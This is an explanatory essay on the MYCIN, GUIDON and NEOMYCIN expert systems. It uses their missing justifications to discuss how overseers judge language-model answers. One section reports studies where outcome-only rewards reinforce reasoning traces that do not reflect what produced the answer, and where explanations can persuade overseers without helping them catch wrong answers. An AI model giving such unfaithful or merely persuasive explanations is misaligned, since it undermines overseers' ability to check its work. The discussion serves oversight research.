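# Why expert performance knowledge fails to teach, and what that means for AI oversight

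## Solving a problem, explaining it and overseeing it

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a computer program that advised physicians on treating infections. One of its rules reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The advice is right because tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in growing bones and permanently blackens a child's teeth, but the rule doesn't mention bones or teeth. William Clancey noticed this omission while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1982) pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the reasons for MYCIN's rules lie outside its rule base.

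The tetracycline rule is an example of performance knowledge, which lets its holder solve problems whether or not it includes the reasons it works. Such knowledge can be excellent and still be hard to pass on. People who rely on language models now face a similar difficulty. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, and the strongest ones answer questions in mathematics, programming and science that many of their users could not. An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, still has to decide whether to accept the answer. The model will usually explain its answer on request, but it is an open question whether the explanation contains what the overseer needs. MYCIN is a good place to start on that question because its builders could read every rule in it.

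### MYCIN's rules and its explanation commands

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if/then rules, 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe gives a typical one in *Details of the Consultation System*. If an organism is gram-negative on a standard staining test, is rod-shaped and grows in air, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

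The .8 is a certainty factor, which the expert who supplied the rule chose on a scale from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). Zero means no evidence, or evidence that balances out. Facts about the patient carried certainty factors too. When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN took the lowest factor among them and multiplied it by the rule's own. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly likely (.8) and growth in air less so (.6). The lowest is .6, so if MYCIN has no earlier evidence about the conclusion, it multiplies .6 by the rule's .8 and records the conclusion at .48.

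MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. Every consultation began with a single rule whose first condition was that some organism required treatment. To test that condition, the program searched for rules that could establish it and found one about organisms associated with significant disease. That rule depended on whether the organism was significant, which led to more rules, including one that depended on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could infer where the sample came from, so the program prompted the physician for the answer. For laboratory results, it prompted the physician first and tried its rules only if the physician did not know.

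Each medical question was asked because of a rule, so explanation was easy to add. Shortliffe had written a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's book, the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the question. Randall Davis, another member of the project, later turned RULE into WHY, which moves up the chain of goals, and added HOW, which moves down it.

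*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rule that needs the fourth. A second WHY brings up the next rule above, which uses the category to identify the organism. If the physician uses HOW to ask about one of the three facts, the program shows the rule that established it. When asked about the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

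Scott and colleagues reasoned that if the rules adequately show why the program took an action, then printing them is enough to explain it. That is a big assumption. In MYCIN, WHY meant only "Which rule uses this piece of information, and what does that rule conclude?" For the tetracycline rule, the program could print only the line about the patient's age.

### How well MYCIN prescribed

MYCIN chose drugs well despite the missing reasons. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a study first published in 1979. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every case from a written summary. The treatment each patient had actually received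 made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
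| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so it probably prescribed about as well as the specialists and much better than the student. The result also covers only written summaries. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, records that the team retired the program's infection rules in 1978 without testing them on hospital wards.

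The judges read only the prescriptions, so a suitable drug would have scored the same whether it was chosen for good reasons or bad ones.

### How a language model learns to reason

Developers now train language models on much the same principle. For hard problems, the model first writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI describes its reasoning models this way in its 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6. When the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

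*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such recipe in detail. In the first version, R1-Zero, the reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to format, chiefly putting the reasoning between the right markers. A program could verify the answers by comparing a number or running code against tests. The developers did not constrain what the reasoning contained, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would hold the model back. On a 2024 mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

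The arithmetic of the reward shows what it leaves out. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the training gives each attempt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the right answer. Each of those four gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.58. If one of the four contains a clean derivation and another contains muddled reasoning that happens to end in the right number, both get 1.73, and training makes both more likely.

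R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek-AI started from several thousand examples of more readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people preferred the result. DeepSeek-AI applied a separate helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

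In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on answers nonetheless produces useful reasoning as a by-product. They used 40 puzzle-like tasks and mainly a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. For the first measure, they cut the model's reasoning trace short at successive points, forced an answer and recorded how far the probability of the model's final answer differed from its probability after the full trace. A score near zero means the trace made almost no difference. For the second, they gave the trace to another model, once with the question and once without, and recorded whether that model arrived at the same answer both times. Training lowered the first score on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17.

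These models are small, and they could learn to do many of the tasks without any written reasoning. Where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both scores reliably rose too, so harder problems may well make models do more of their reasoning in the trace. The deficit can also be repaired. A short round of training on good examples beforehand raised both scores. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the individual steps of a logical argument the target of training, because a correct answer may rest on an invalid step and a wrong answer may contain valid ones. It reports average gains of 6.39% and 5.00% over strong baselines for two families of models. The problem therefore comes from rewarding only the answer, and developers can choose a different reward.

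### Four properties of an explanation

"Good explanation" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. MYCIN's printed rules were faithful because they were the rules the program was running. An explanation is justifying if it gives the reason a rule or step is correct. A pharmacology textbook would justify the tetracycline rule well, but it would not be a faithful account of how MYCIN arrived at its advice, because MYCIN did not contain the textbook's explanation.

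Reasoning is legible if a reader of a stated ability can follow and use it, so a MYCIN rule about gram-negative rods is legible to a physician but probably not to the patient. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) already wanted a medical program to be faithful, meaning that its explanations represent its own reasoning, and legible, meaning that users at any level of expertise can understand its steps.

A solution is checkable if a weaker checker can judge whether it is correct, accepting right solutions and rejecting wrong ones. Rejecting wrong ones is the harder part. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may be legible, and a reader can follow it to the end and agree without having checked whether the answer is correct. The second measure that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used does not fully measure checkability, because a trace that leads firmly to a wrong answer can score as well as one that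 leads to the right answer.

### What a student needs and what an overseer needs

A student needs to solve the next case alone. Clancey argued that a reason helps with this partly by making the rule easier to remember, and that it need not be true to do so. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the story, but it still works as a memory aid. An expert who knows the true reason for a rule can also see when an unusual case calls for breaking it.

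An overseer needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, including answers the overseer could not have produced. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but said he meant making clear what someone does not understand more than showing that something is right. Making things clear is the teacher's task, while an overseer needs something closer to showing that an answer is right.

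MYCIN's builders meant its explanations to serve both learners and the physicians who had to judge its advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists education, acceptance and persuasion among their purposes for explanation, and adds that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for acting on a program's advice. Persuasion is an awkward goal for oversight, because an explanation can make a physician equally readier to accept good and bad prescriptions without helping the physician tell them apart. Oversight should be judged by the gap between how often the overseer accepts right answers and how often the overseer accepts wrong ones.

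The two needs overlap, because someone who has learned to solve a kind of problem can check an answer by working it out themselves. But that takes time, and it doesn't help when the system is better at the problem than anyone available to check its answers.

Either need can also be met without the other. Anyone who can multiply can check the claim that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but knowing the two factors doesn't show anyone how to factor the next number. The reverse can also happen. In one of the ten meningitis cases, a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. An explanation could show, correctly and memorably, why steroids make certain bacterial infections more likely, recommend treating those bacteria, and leave out the week of headache. A student would be better prepared for the next patient on steroids, but an overseer who relied on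 the explanation would approve the wrong drug.

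## What MYCIN's rules lacked when GUIDON taught from them

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in early 1975, and a tutoring program soon became his thesis topic. The plan looked straightforward because MYCIN prescribed well, its rules were already in a form that a program could print in English, and the project had a library of more than 100 patient cases to use as exercises. The tutor, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) reviews what went wrong with GUIDON and the research that followed.

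### A tutor built around MYCIN's cases

In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey calls GUIDON a case method tutor. The student plays a consulting physician. GUIDON gives the patient's age, sex, race and any laboratory reports, and the student asks for whatever else might matter, such as whether the patient fell ill in hospital or ever lived in California's San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN has already worked through the same case, so GUIDON can compare the student's questions with MYCIN's, and the student's conclusions with the ones MYCIN would draw from the same facts.

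The dialogue deals with one goal at a time. If the goal is to find the type of infection, GUIDON treats a question as irrelevant unless some rule uses the answer to reach that goal. This restricts the student but makes the student's reasoning much easier for a program to follow. The student can still ask for a hint, a quiz, a list of relevant factors or a summary of the evidence, and can switch to another goal.

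GUIDON also has to choose what to discuss, because a single case involves far too many rules to cover. It does this with about 200 tutoring rules, which cover 40 kinds of dialogue situation. One of them scores MYCIN's rules by how much they would change the current conclusion. A MYCIN rule that would leave the evidence insignificant scores .05, and one that would strongly contradict an earlier conclusion scores .90. These scores were first guesses, which Clancey expected to adjust with experience.

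The tutoring rules contain no medicine. To see whether they would work in another subject, Clancey replaced MYCIN's rules with those of SACON, a program that advises engineers on structural analysis. After about an hour of small changes, GUIDON was asking what a flat, continuous floor section tells you about its shape. (It is a plate.)

### How GUIDON estimated what a student knew

GUIDON keeps a running estimate of which MYCIN rules the student knows. Clancey calls this an overlay model, because it represents the student's knowledge as a subset of the expert program's. When the student offers a hypothesis, GUIDON looks for the rules that could have led to it.

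In one sample dialogue, the student suggests that Diplococcus, Pseudomonas or Neisseria might be causing a patient's meningitis. Three of MYCIN's rules support Pseudomonas. One is based on the patient's burns, another on a low white blood cell count, and the third on the fact that the patient caught the infection in hospital. But the white-cell and hospital rules also support *E. coli* and Klebsiella, which the student did not mention. GUIDON therefore gives a certainty factor of −.70 to the belief that the student used either of those rules.

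GUIDON then makes a second pass to look for patterns. The burns rule is now the only likely source of the student's answer about Pseudomonas, so its score rises by .40. Hospital infection appears only in rules that the student seems to have missed, so the scores of those rules fall by another .30.

GUIDON uses the result to choose its questions. It confirms Diplococcus and Pseudomonas and prints the evidence for each. It also confirms that the patient's age is a reason to suspect Neisseria, then asks whether the hospital infection and the patient's exposure to other diseases support it too. The student answers no, and GUIDON confirms that both are good reasons to rule it out. Finally, it asks which facts point to the two organisms the student missed.

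Although nobody wrote MYCIN's rules for teaching, GUIDON could teach a lot from them. The rules worked well for finding out which associations between facts and organisms a student had learned, but problems arose when a student reached a hypothesis by a different route from MYCIN's.

### The 34-year-old patient

Clancey calls one exchange pivotal. In an experiment with a 34-year-old patient, a student had tentative information suggesting meningitis and proposed *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes it.

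GUIDON found that MYCIN had not reached a conclusion about the organism, so a tutoring rule prompted the student for his evidence. He typed AGE, and GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for Neisseria.

But MYCIN had a rule that if the patient is between 15 and 55, Neisseria is one of the organisms to consider. GUIDON rejected the student's hypothesis and his reason even though both agreed with this rule.

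Besides the patient's age, the rule requires that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial and that the laboratory saw no organisms on the stained sample. MYCIN had not yet settled all of these conditions, so it could not apply the rule. GUIDON rejected the student's evidence because it had no conclusion to compare with his, and it would have rejected any other evidence he typed next.

In Clancey's reconstruction, MYCIN considers bacteria that haven't been seen in a sample, such as Neisseria, only after a long series of steps. It first determines whether there is an infection and which one, then whether any cultures are contaminated, whether any show significant growth and whether they identify the organism, and then whether the meningitis is bacterial. The student had gone straight from the patient's age and a suspicion of meningitis to a likely culprit. This is closer to what physicians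 do, since they form a hypothesis early and choose questions to test it.

In MYCIN's Neisseria rule, the patient's age is itself evidence. Another rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic, and it concludes that the cause may be Diplococcus or *E. coli*. The age condition in that rule is only there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Clancey calls such a condition a screening clause. MYCIN stored both age conditions in the same form. Letting GUIDON accept any fact that appears in a rule supporting the student's hypothesis would therefore not fix the problem, because GUIDON would then accept "the patient is 34" as a reason to suspect *E. coli*.

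Labelling the conditions would have solved only part of the problem. In the sample dialogue about the burned patient, GUIDON singled out age as the evidence for Neisseria. It could do this because a physician had listed the conditions shared by families of rules, and GUIDON removed these to find the key evidence in each rule. In that case, however, MYCIN had already applied the rule. Clancey concluded that to answer the student with the 34-year-old patient, GUIDON would need the link between age and Neisseria stored separately from MYCIN's search order. It would also need a description of the student's strategy to recognise what he was doing.

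The student may have been wrong about the organism, since this patient had caught the infection in hospital, which can count against Neisseria in MYCIN's rules. But GUIDON did not mention this. It rejected a reasonable first guess because MYCIN had not yet got that far.

### Structural, strategic and support knowledge

Around 1980, Clancey went through MYCIN's 400 or so rules to work out how to rebuild them for teaching. He sorted what he found missing into structural, strategic and support knowledge.

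His main example is the steroids rule. It has four conditions: the infection needing treatment is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

Support knowledge justifies the rule. Here, steroids weaken the immune response, so normally harmless bacteria in the body can cause an infection.

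Structural knowledge is the set of categories that organise the facts. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, making the patient a "compromised host" in medical terms. The bacteria in the rule are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Together these categories give the more general rule that patients with weakened defences get meningitis from unusual bacteria. A student who learns the general rule can make sense of the steroids rule and several others. MYCIN contained none of these categories. Clancey notes that its knowledge base doesn't even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

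Strategic knowledge is a plan for choosing what to consider next. A physician who has already listed the common causes might ask what could make this patient unusual, and so think of steroids. This strategy isn't specific to steroids or meningitis, so a student could use it for other diseases.

Part of MYCIN's strategy was hidden in the order of its rules' conditions. About 40 of the rules begin with the same three conditions (meningitis, circumstantial evidence, bacterial). MYCIN checks conditions in order, so it determines whether the patient has meningitis before considering whether it is bacterial. The physicians who wrote the rules chose that order to move from the general disease to the specific one. They did not record this reason, and MYCIN could not give it when a user asked.

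In other places, the order of MYCIN's questions followed no plan. In one consultation it asks about alcoholism, then about hospital infection, a throat condition and an ear infection, and then about removal of the spleen. The first and last of these questions concern *Diplococcus*, while the three between them concern a different bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*. Clancey traced the sequence to the order in which the builders had happened to enter the rules. This didn't harm the prescriptions, since MYCIN tried all the rules anyway. But a student would find no logic in the order of the questions, and nobody at a bedside could try hundreds of rules as MYCIN did.

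Clancey found the same scheme useful for interviewing physicians. He would ask why they had done something and sort their answers by kind. For a child who needs an antibiotic, the answers might look like this:

| A physician's answer | What it gives the listener |
|---|---|
| The child is under 8, so I won't use tetracycline | The rule itself |
| The drug binds to growing teeth and discolours them | Support knowledge (the justification) |
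| Age is one of the contraindications, the reasons for avoiding a drug | Structural knowledge |
| I go through the contraindications when I am choosing a drug | Strategic knowledge |

All four are proper answers to the question "why?" MYCIN could give only the first.

### Four kinds of justification

Before justifying a rule, a teacher has to know what sort of reason lies behind it. Clancey found four sorts in MYCIN:

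- An identification rule classifies something by its properties. If an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, it may belong to the genus Bacteroides (.6).
- A causal rule links a cause and an effect. Some of these rules run from a disease to its symptoms. More often they run from an earlier problem to a disease it makes likelier, as the steroids rule does.
- A world fact rule uses common knowledge. Male patients are not pregnant. A young man might be a military recruit, and recruits live in crowded quarters where disease spreads easily.
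- A definition rule follows from what a term means. If a patient swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the treatment is not adequate, because "adequate" means that enough of the drug is in the body.

Stating the property, fact or definition is usually enough to justify an identification, world fact or definition rule. Causal rules need more because they depend on an underlying disease process, which researchers may understand well or hardly at all. Sometimes researchers know only that two things occur together, and sometimes they know which causes which but not under what conditions. In the revised version of his paper, Clancey puts most of MYCIN's causal rules in this second group. Many of them had no complete justification in 1980, in MYCIN or anywhere else.

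The certainty factors also needed explaining. According to Clancey, the factors in causal rules generally combine the strength of the association with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. An expert might give a dangerous organism a higher number because missing it would be disastrous. The .4 for *E. coli* in the steroids rule looks like a probability, and a student who saw only that number could not separate the strength of the association from the judgement about costs and benefits.

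### The tetracycline rule in full

The rule against giving tetracycline to children under 8 is a causal rule, and a short one. (Clancey later put the limit at 7.) Written out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
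5. The physician should therefore not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN had only the first and last steps. Of the steps in between, chelation and discoloration are matters of chemistry and biology, while the fourth step is a social judgement that people don't want black teeth.

The difference matters if a child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows that the rule is there to prevent discoloured teeth can see that the harm is cosmetic, weigh it against the infection and prescribe the drug. Someone who knows only the rule can't make that comparison, because the rule would be worded the same way if the harm were fatal.

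Knowing the reasons behind rules also helps with cases that the rule writers did not foresee. Clancey recalls that a form of meningitis caused by Coccidioides, a fungus found in the San Joaquin Valley, once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Physicians normally expected it in people who had been to the valley, so they routinely asked about travel there. This time, newspapers reported, freak winds had carried the organism to the patients. A physician who understood that people caught the disease through contact with the organism could explain the new cases, even though a rule about travel did not cover them.

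GUIDON did have reasons for some rules. For the rule linking burns to Pseudomonas, a medical expert supplied a paragraph of justification and a reference to a journal article. The paragraph, which Clancey reproduces, explains that the surface of a severe burn is sterile for a short time before bacteria colonise it. Gram-negative organisms dominate by the third day, and by the fifth they have invaded the tissue well below the surface. A student can work out from this that the rule fits a patient burned last week better than one burned this morning. The rule doesn't make this distinction, because its only condition is that the patient has been seriously burned. GUIDON could print the paragraph but could not reason from it.

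### How far an explanation should go

The five-step explanation of the tetracycline rule could easily have fifty steps. Someone could ask which molecules or ions are involved in step 2, and a few more questions would lead to the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth.

Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept. Physicians avoid other drugs for causing nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Someone who has met a few of these cases already understands that a drug's effects on the body can make it a bad choice. Tooth discoloration is another such effect, so the explanation can stop there. The detail a good explanation needs therefore depends on the listener and the purpose, and MYCIN's rules contained nothing about either.

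Explaining a rule therefore often means moving to more general ideas. One MYCIN rule links a white blood cell count below 2.5 to *E. coli*, Pseudomonas and Klebsiella. Clancey explains the link. A count that low is called leukopenia, a form of weakened immunity. It makes the patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts get infections from bacteria that already live in the body, including the three in the rule. The explanation moves from a laboratory value to a general account of infection and then to particular organisms, without mentioning molecules.

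MYCIN's rule about protein in the spinal fluid shows how much an underlying explanation can reduce what a student has to learn. The rule divides the protein level into five ranges and attaches 18 certainty factors to them, for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. An expert summarized it for Clancey by saying that he thinks of a virus below 40 and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis above 100. Asked to go further, he explained that a low level suggests a short-term process and a high one a severe or long-term process, and that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. That last idea is easy to remember, and a student could use it to work out the rough pattern of the certainty factors, but inferring the idea from the factors would require already knowing some medicine.

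Clancey demonstrated the approach with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that Diplococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels from the lungs to the brain's membranes through the blood.

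The program could do this only because someone had first worked out what each condition was for. It removed the screening clauses and the conditions that set the context. In the vast majority of rules, this left a single condition, which was what the rule was about. Where more than one remained, they were causally linked. For example, a rash of small spots suggests Neisseria unless the patient has leukaemia, because leukaemia might be causing the rash.

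### Reasons the physicians could not give

MYCIN's programmers failed to write down some of what the physicians knew, such as the order of the conditions and the word "leukopenia", which physicians use and MYCIN's rules do not. But the justifications for the rules were often missing before the programmers wrote them.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and successfully followed, the physicians very often could not explain why the rules were correct. Others gave a reason, but so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey gives no count of physicians or rules, so "very often" is an impression from interviews, not a measured rate.

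Rules like MYCIN's go from a situation to a conclusion without the steps in between. Clancey thought their authors had generally not built them out of smaller steps, although researchers often called such rules compiled knowledge, a term that suggests the expert once had the steps and combined them. The rules were compiled in the sense that somebody could expand them, but the causal model behind a rule might be incomplete, or the expert might never have learned it. In the revised version, Clancey describes the rules as patterns of reasoning that evolved to cope with ordinary problems.

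If a physician knows why a rule works but the programmer left the reason out, a better interview will recover it. If the physician never knew, the reason has to come from a textbook or from research. An explanation reconstructed from those sources may be exactly what a student needs, but it does not faithfully describe how the decision was made, because that knowledge played no part in it.

Leaving out the causal steps also helps someone solving a problem. Physicians cannot check many of those steps at the bedside. They rarely observe how an organism got into the body, for instance, and often infer it from the diagnosis afterwards. Clancey saw physicians turn to causal reasoning mainly when a finding was odd, or when they wanted to check that a finished diagnosis made sense. If a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, a physician asks how it got there and whether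 the patient has had dental work recently. In ordinary cases, the expert goes from the observations to the likely causes. A student who tried to derive every diagnosis from the underlying biology would be slow.

For this reason, Clancey doubted that one set of rules could both produce a diagnosis efficiently and model the disease. The justifications had to be recorded separately, partly repeating what was in the rules, so asking experts to write longer rules would not have fixed GUIDON.

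### A false reason that helps students

The story that bacteria "eat" glucose poses a different problem because it helps students even though it has been discredited. According to Clancey, it works by analogy. Glucose is a food and animals eat food, so students can easily imagine bacteria eating glucose.

The falsehood starts to matter in unusual cases. A physician can use the tetracycline explanation to decide when to break the rule because it correctly identifies the harm. The glucose story also has implications, and might lead someone to expect, for example, that more bacteria always means less glucose. But a student who knows only the story can't tell which of its implications to trust, so it can be a poor guide to exceptions even though it supports the rule.

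Clancey describes the mnemonic as a familiar habit of medical teaching and cites no experiment on how much it helped, so the evidence that it works is that teachers have long used it.

### Whether GUIDON's students learned

Clancey's test for GUIDON was whether students facing new and difficult cases would ask for the relevant information and draw appropriate conclusions. There is no sign that anyone ran this test as a controlled experiment. In 1979, one second-year medical student worked through a case with the program for nearly four hours, but the purpose was to produce a transcript that would demonstrate its features. Clancey's review of the project's work from 1979 to 1985 reports no comparison between students who used GUIDON and students who did not.

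The case against MYCIN's rules as teaching material therefore rests on analysis of the rules and the dialogues, which is strong evidence about what the rules contained, regardless of how many students took part. Anyone who reads the tetracycline rule can see that it doesn't mention teeth, and the exchange about the 34-year-old patient shows GUIDON rejecting an answer that one of its own rules supports.

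The evidence about learning is much weaker. GUIDON's students were expected to have some medical training, and they may have supplied many of the missing reasons themselves. If they did learn poorly, the missing reasons would not be the only possible cause. Clancey had already found in early use that the program's dialogues became tedious and complicated unless it was selective about what to discuss. An experiment to separate these causes would need two versions of GUIDON that differed only in whether they gave the reasons, and would then test students on new cases, including some in which following the rule is a mistake.

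## How later expert systems supplied the missing reasons

A program can give only the reasons that someone has supplied, and from the late 1970s researchers tried three ways of supplying them. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, kept its diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. XPLAIN generated the consulting program and recorded the reason for each part. Reconstructive explanation used a separate process to build an argument for the expert system's answer, without changing the system.

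### NEOMYCIN and the Beckett recordings

MYCIN advised on meningitis and blood infections, but only after a physician had suspected one of them and ordered the tests. A student also has to learn that earlier step. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) therefore describes a program that starts from complaints such as headache and fever and also considers causes other than infection, including tumours and poisoning.

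There were now too many possible causes for the program to work through them all from the top, as MYCIN did, so it needed a physician's way of narrowing them down. *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (Clancey, 1985) explains that the team gave a physician cases to solve and studied how he went about it, rather than inventing another formal notation in which "an accommodating physician might distort what he knew".

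The physician was Tim Beckett, who had a reputation at Stanford as a good teacher. Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger taped some of his classes, as well as interviews with him. In one class, a student playing the physician asked another, playing the patient, whether gargling made the problem better or worse. Beckett interrupted to ask how the answer would help the student "move down different diagnoses", and suggested starting with a couple of general questions. Another time, when a student was about to concentrate on infections, Beckett warned against "leaving out the important things on top".

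This advice contains almost no medicine. When Beckett did mention medical facts, he usually tied them to a general instruction. For example, he told students to think of common causes and of serious ones that may be rare, then asked which serious infections can get into the throat. Clancey built NEOMYCIN to work the same way. A general instruction determines what kind of fact the program needs, and the program then looks it up in its medical knowledge.

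The general instructions are called metarules. When two possible diagnoses differ in some feature, such as how long the disease lasts or where in the body it occurs, one metarule directs the program to ask a question that separates them. By 1986 there were 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks such as testing a hypothesis or refining it. None of them contains a medical term, and together they control every question and every inference. Randall Davis had introduced metarules in the MYCIN project, but his mixed medical facts with procedure.

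The medical knowledge also had to come apart. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism has five conditions, and Clancey and Letsinger show what each of them contributes:

| Condition in MYCIN's rule | Where NEOMYCIN keeps the knowledge |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | The disease taxonomy, in which meningitis is a kind of infection |
| The meningitis is bacterial | The disease taxonomy, in which bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis |
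| There is only circumstantial evidence | Rules for combining circumstantial and laboratory evidence |
| The patient is at least 17 | A screening rule about who is likely to be an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | A rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium Diplococcus |

MYCIN had applied the principle about circumstantial evidence in 40 pairs of rules without ever stating it. Clancey observed that recombining NEOMYCIN's procedure with its medical facts would produce something very much like MYCIN's rules.

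The taxonomy is a tree of disease processes, with broad categories such as infection and injury near the top and more specific diseases below. A patient's first symptoms usually suggest something in the middle. The program then moves up the tree to check the broad category and down to find the specific disease. In one sample case, a four-year-old boy has double vision. NEOMYCIN classes this as a neurological sign, considers meningitis (.7) and asks how many days he has had such signs. The answer is 13, which counts for chronic meningitis (.3) and against acute meningitis (−.3). MYCIN had neither category.

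NEOMYCIN's taxonomy stops where further detail would not change the treatment. The program doesn't identify the virus in viral meningitis, because physicians treat all the types alike, "with a lot of aspirin and orange juice", as Clancey puts it.

### What NEOMYCIN's answer to WHY added

MYCIN's WHY command moved up through its rules. Diane Hasling, Clancey and Glenn Rennels rewrote it for NEOMYCIN to move up through the tasks instead. In one consultation, the program asks whether the patient has had seizures. It asks because a metarule chose meningitis as the hypothesis to focus on and started the task of testing it, and seizures are one of the findings that bear on that hypothesis.

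The explanation leaves out routine steps such as applying a list of rules. It mentions a task when the focus changes, for example when the program moves from a list of hypotheses to a single one. A student therefore learns why the question comes up at this point and can apply the same reason to a patient with a different disease.

NEOMYCIN is much weaker on why a finding points to a disease. The 1981 design includes some causal explanations, such as the one linking alcoholism to Diplococcus. But Clancey concentrated on strategic knowledge (the plan) and structural knowledge (the categories), because GUIDON needed them most and because he thought there was a limited amount of each to record. In interviews he steered physicians away from what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations".

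NEOMYCIN also contains no reasons for its own strategy. A tutor would need to know why the metarules come in a certain order, but the program doesn't record this, just as MYCIN didn't record the reasons for the order of its conditions. Clancey saw the parallel and remarked that there was "apparently no end to this criticism".

The evidence that the strategy helps students is thin. Clancey's group analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that it clearly followed the procedure Beckett taught. But the best student might have reasoned well under any teacher, and Clancey claimed only an "existence proof". He also describes working through Beckett's cases without much medical knowledge. He knew he should consider the common and serious causes, and he knew he didn't know what they were, so he could at least ask sensible questions. This is an anecdote, but it suggests how a strategy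 could help a learner find out which facts to learn.

### Programs that grew out of NEOMYCIN

Because the metarules contain no medical knowledge, Clancey's group could reuse them. They turned the procedure into a general tool called HERACLES and used it to build CASTER, which diagnoses faults in iron cast in sand moulds. If a casting has cavities from shrinkage, CASTER works back to possible causes, such as a broken mould or a blocked supply of metal, and from there to the stage of manufacture that went wrong. This reuse supports the claim that the strategy is general, at least for diagnosis.

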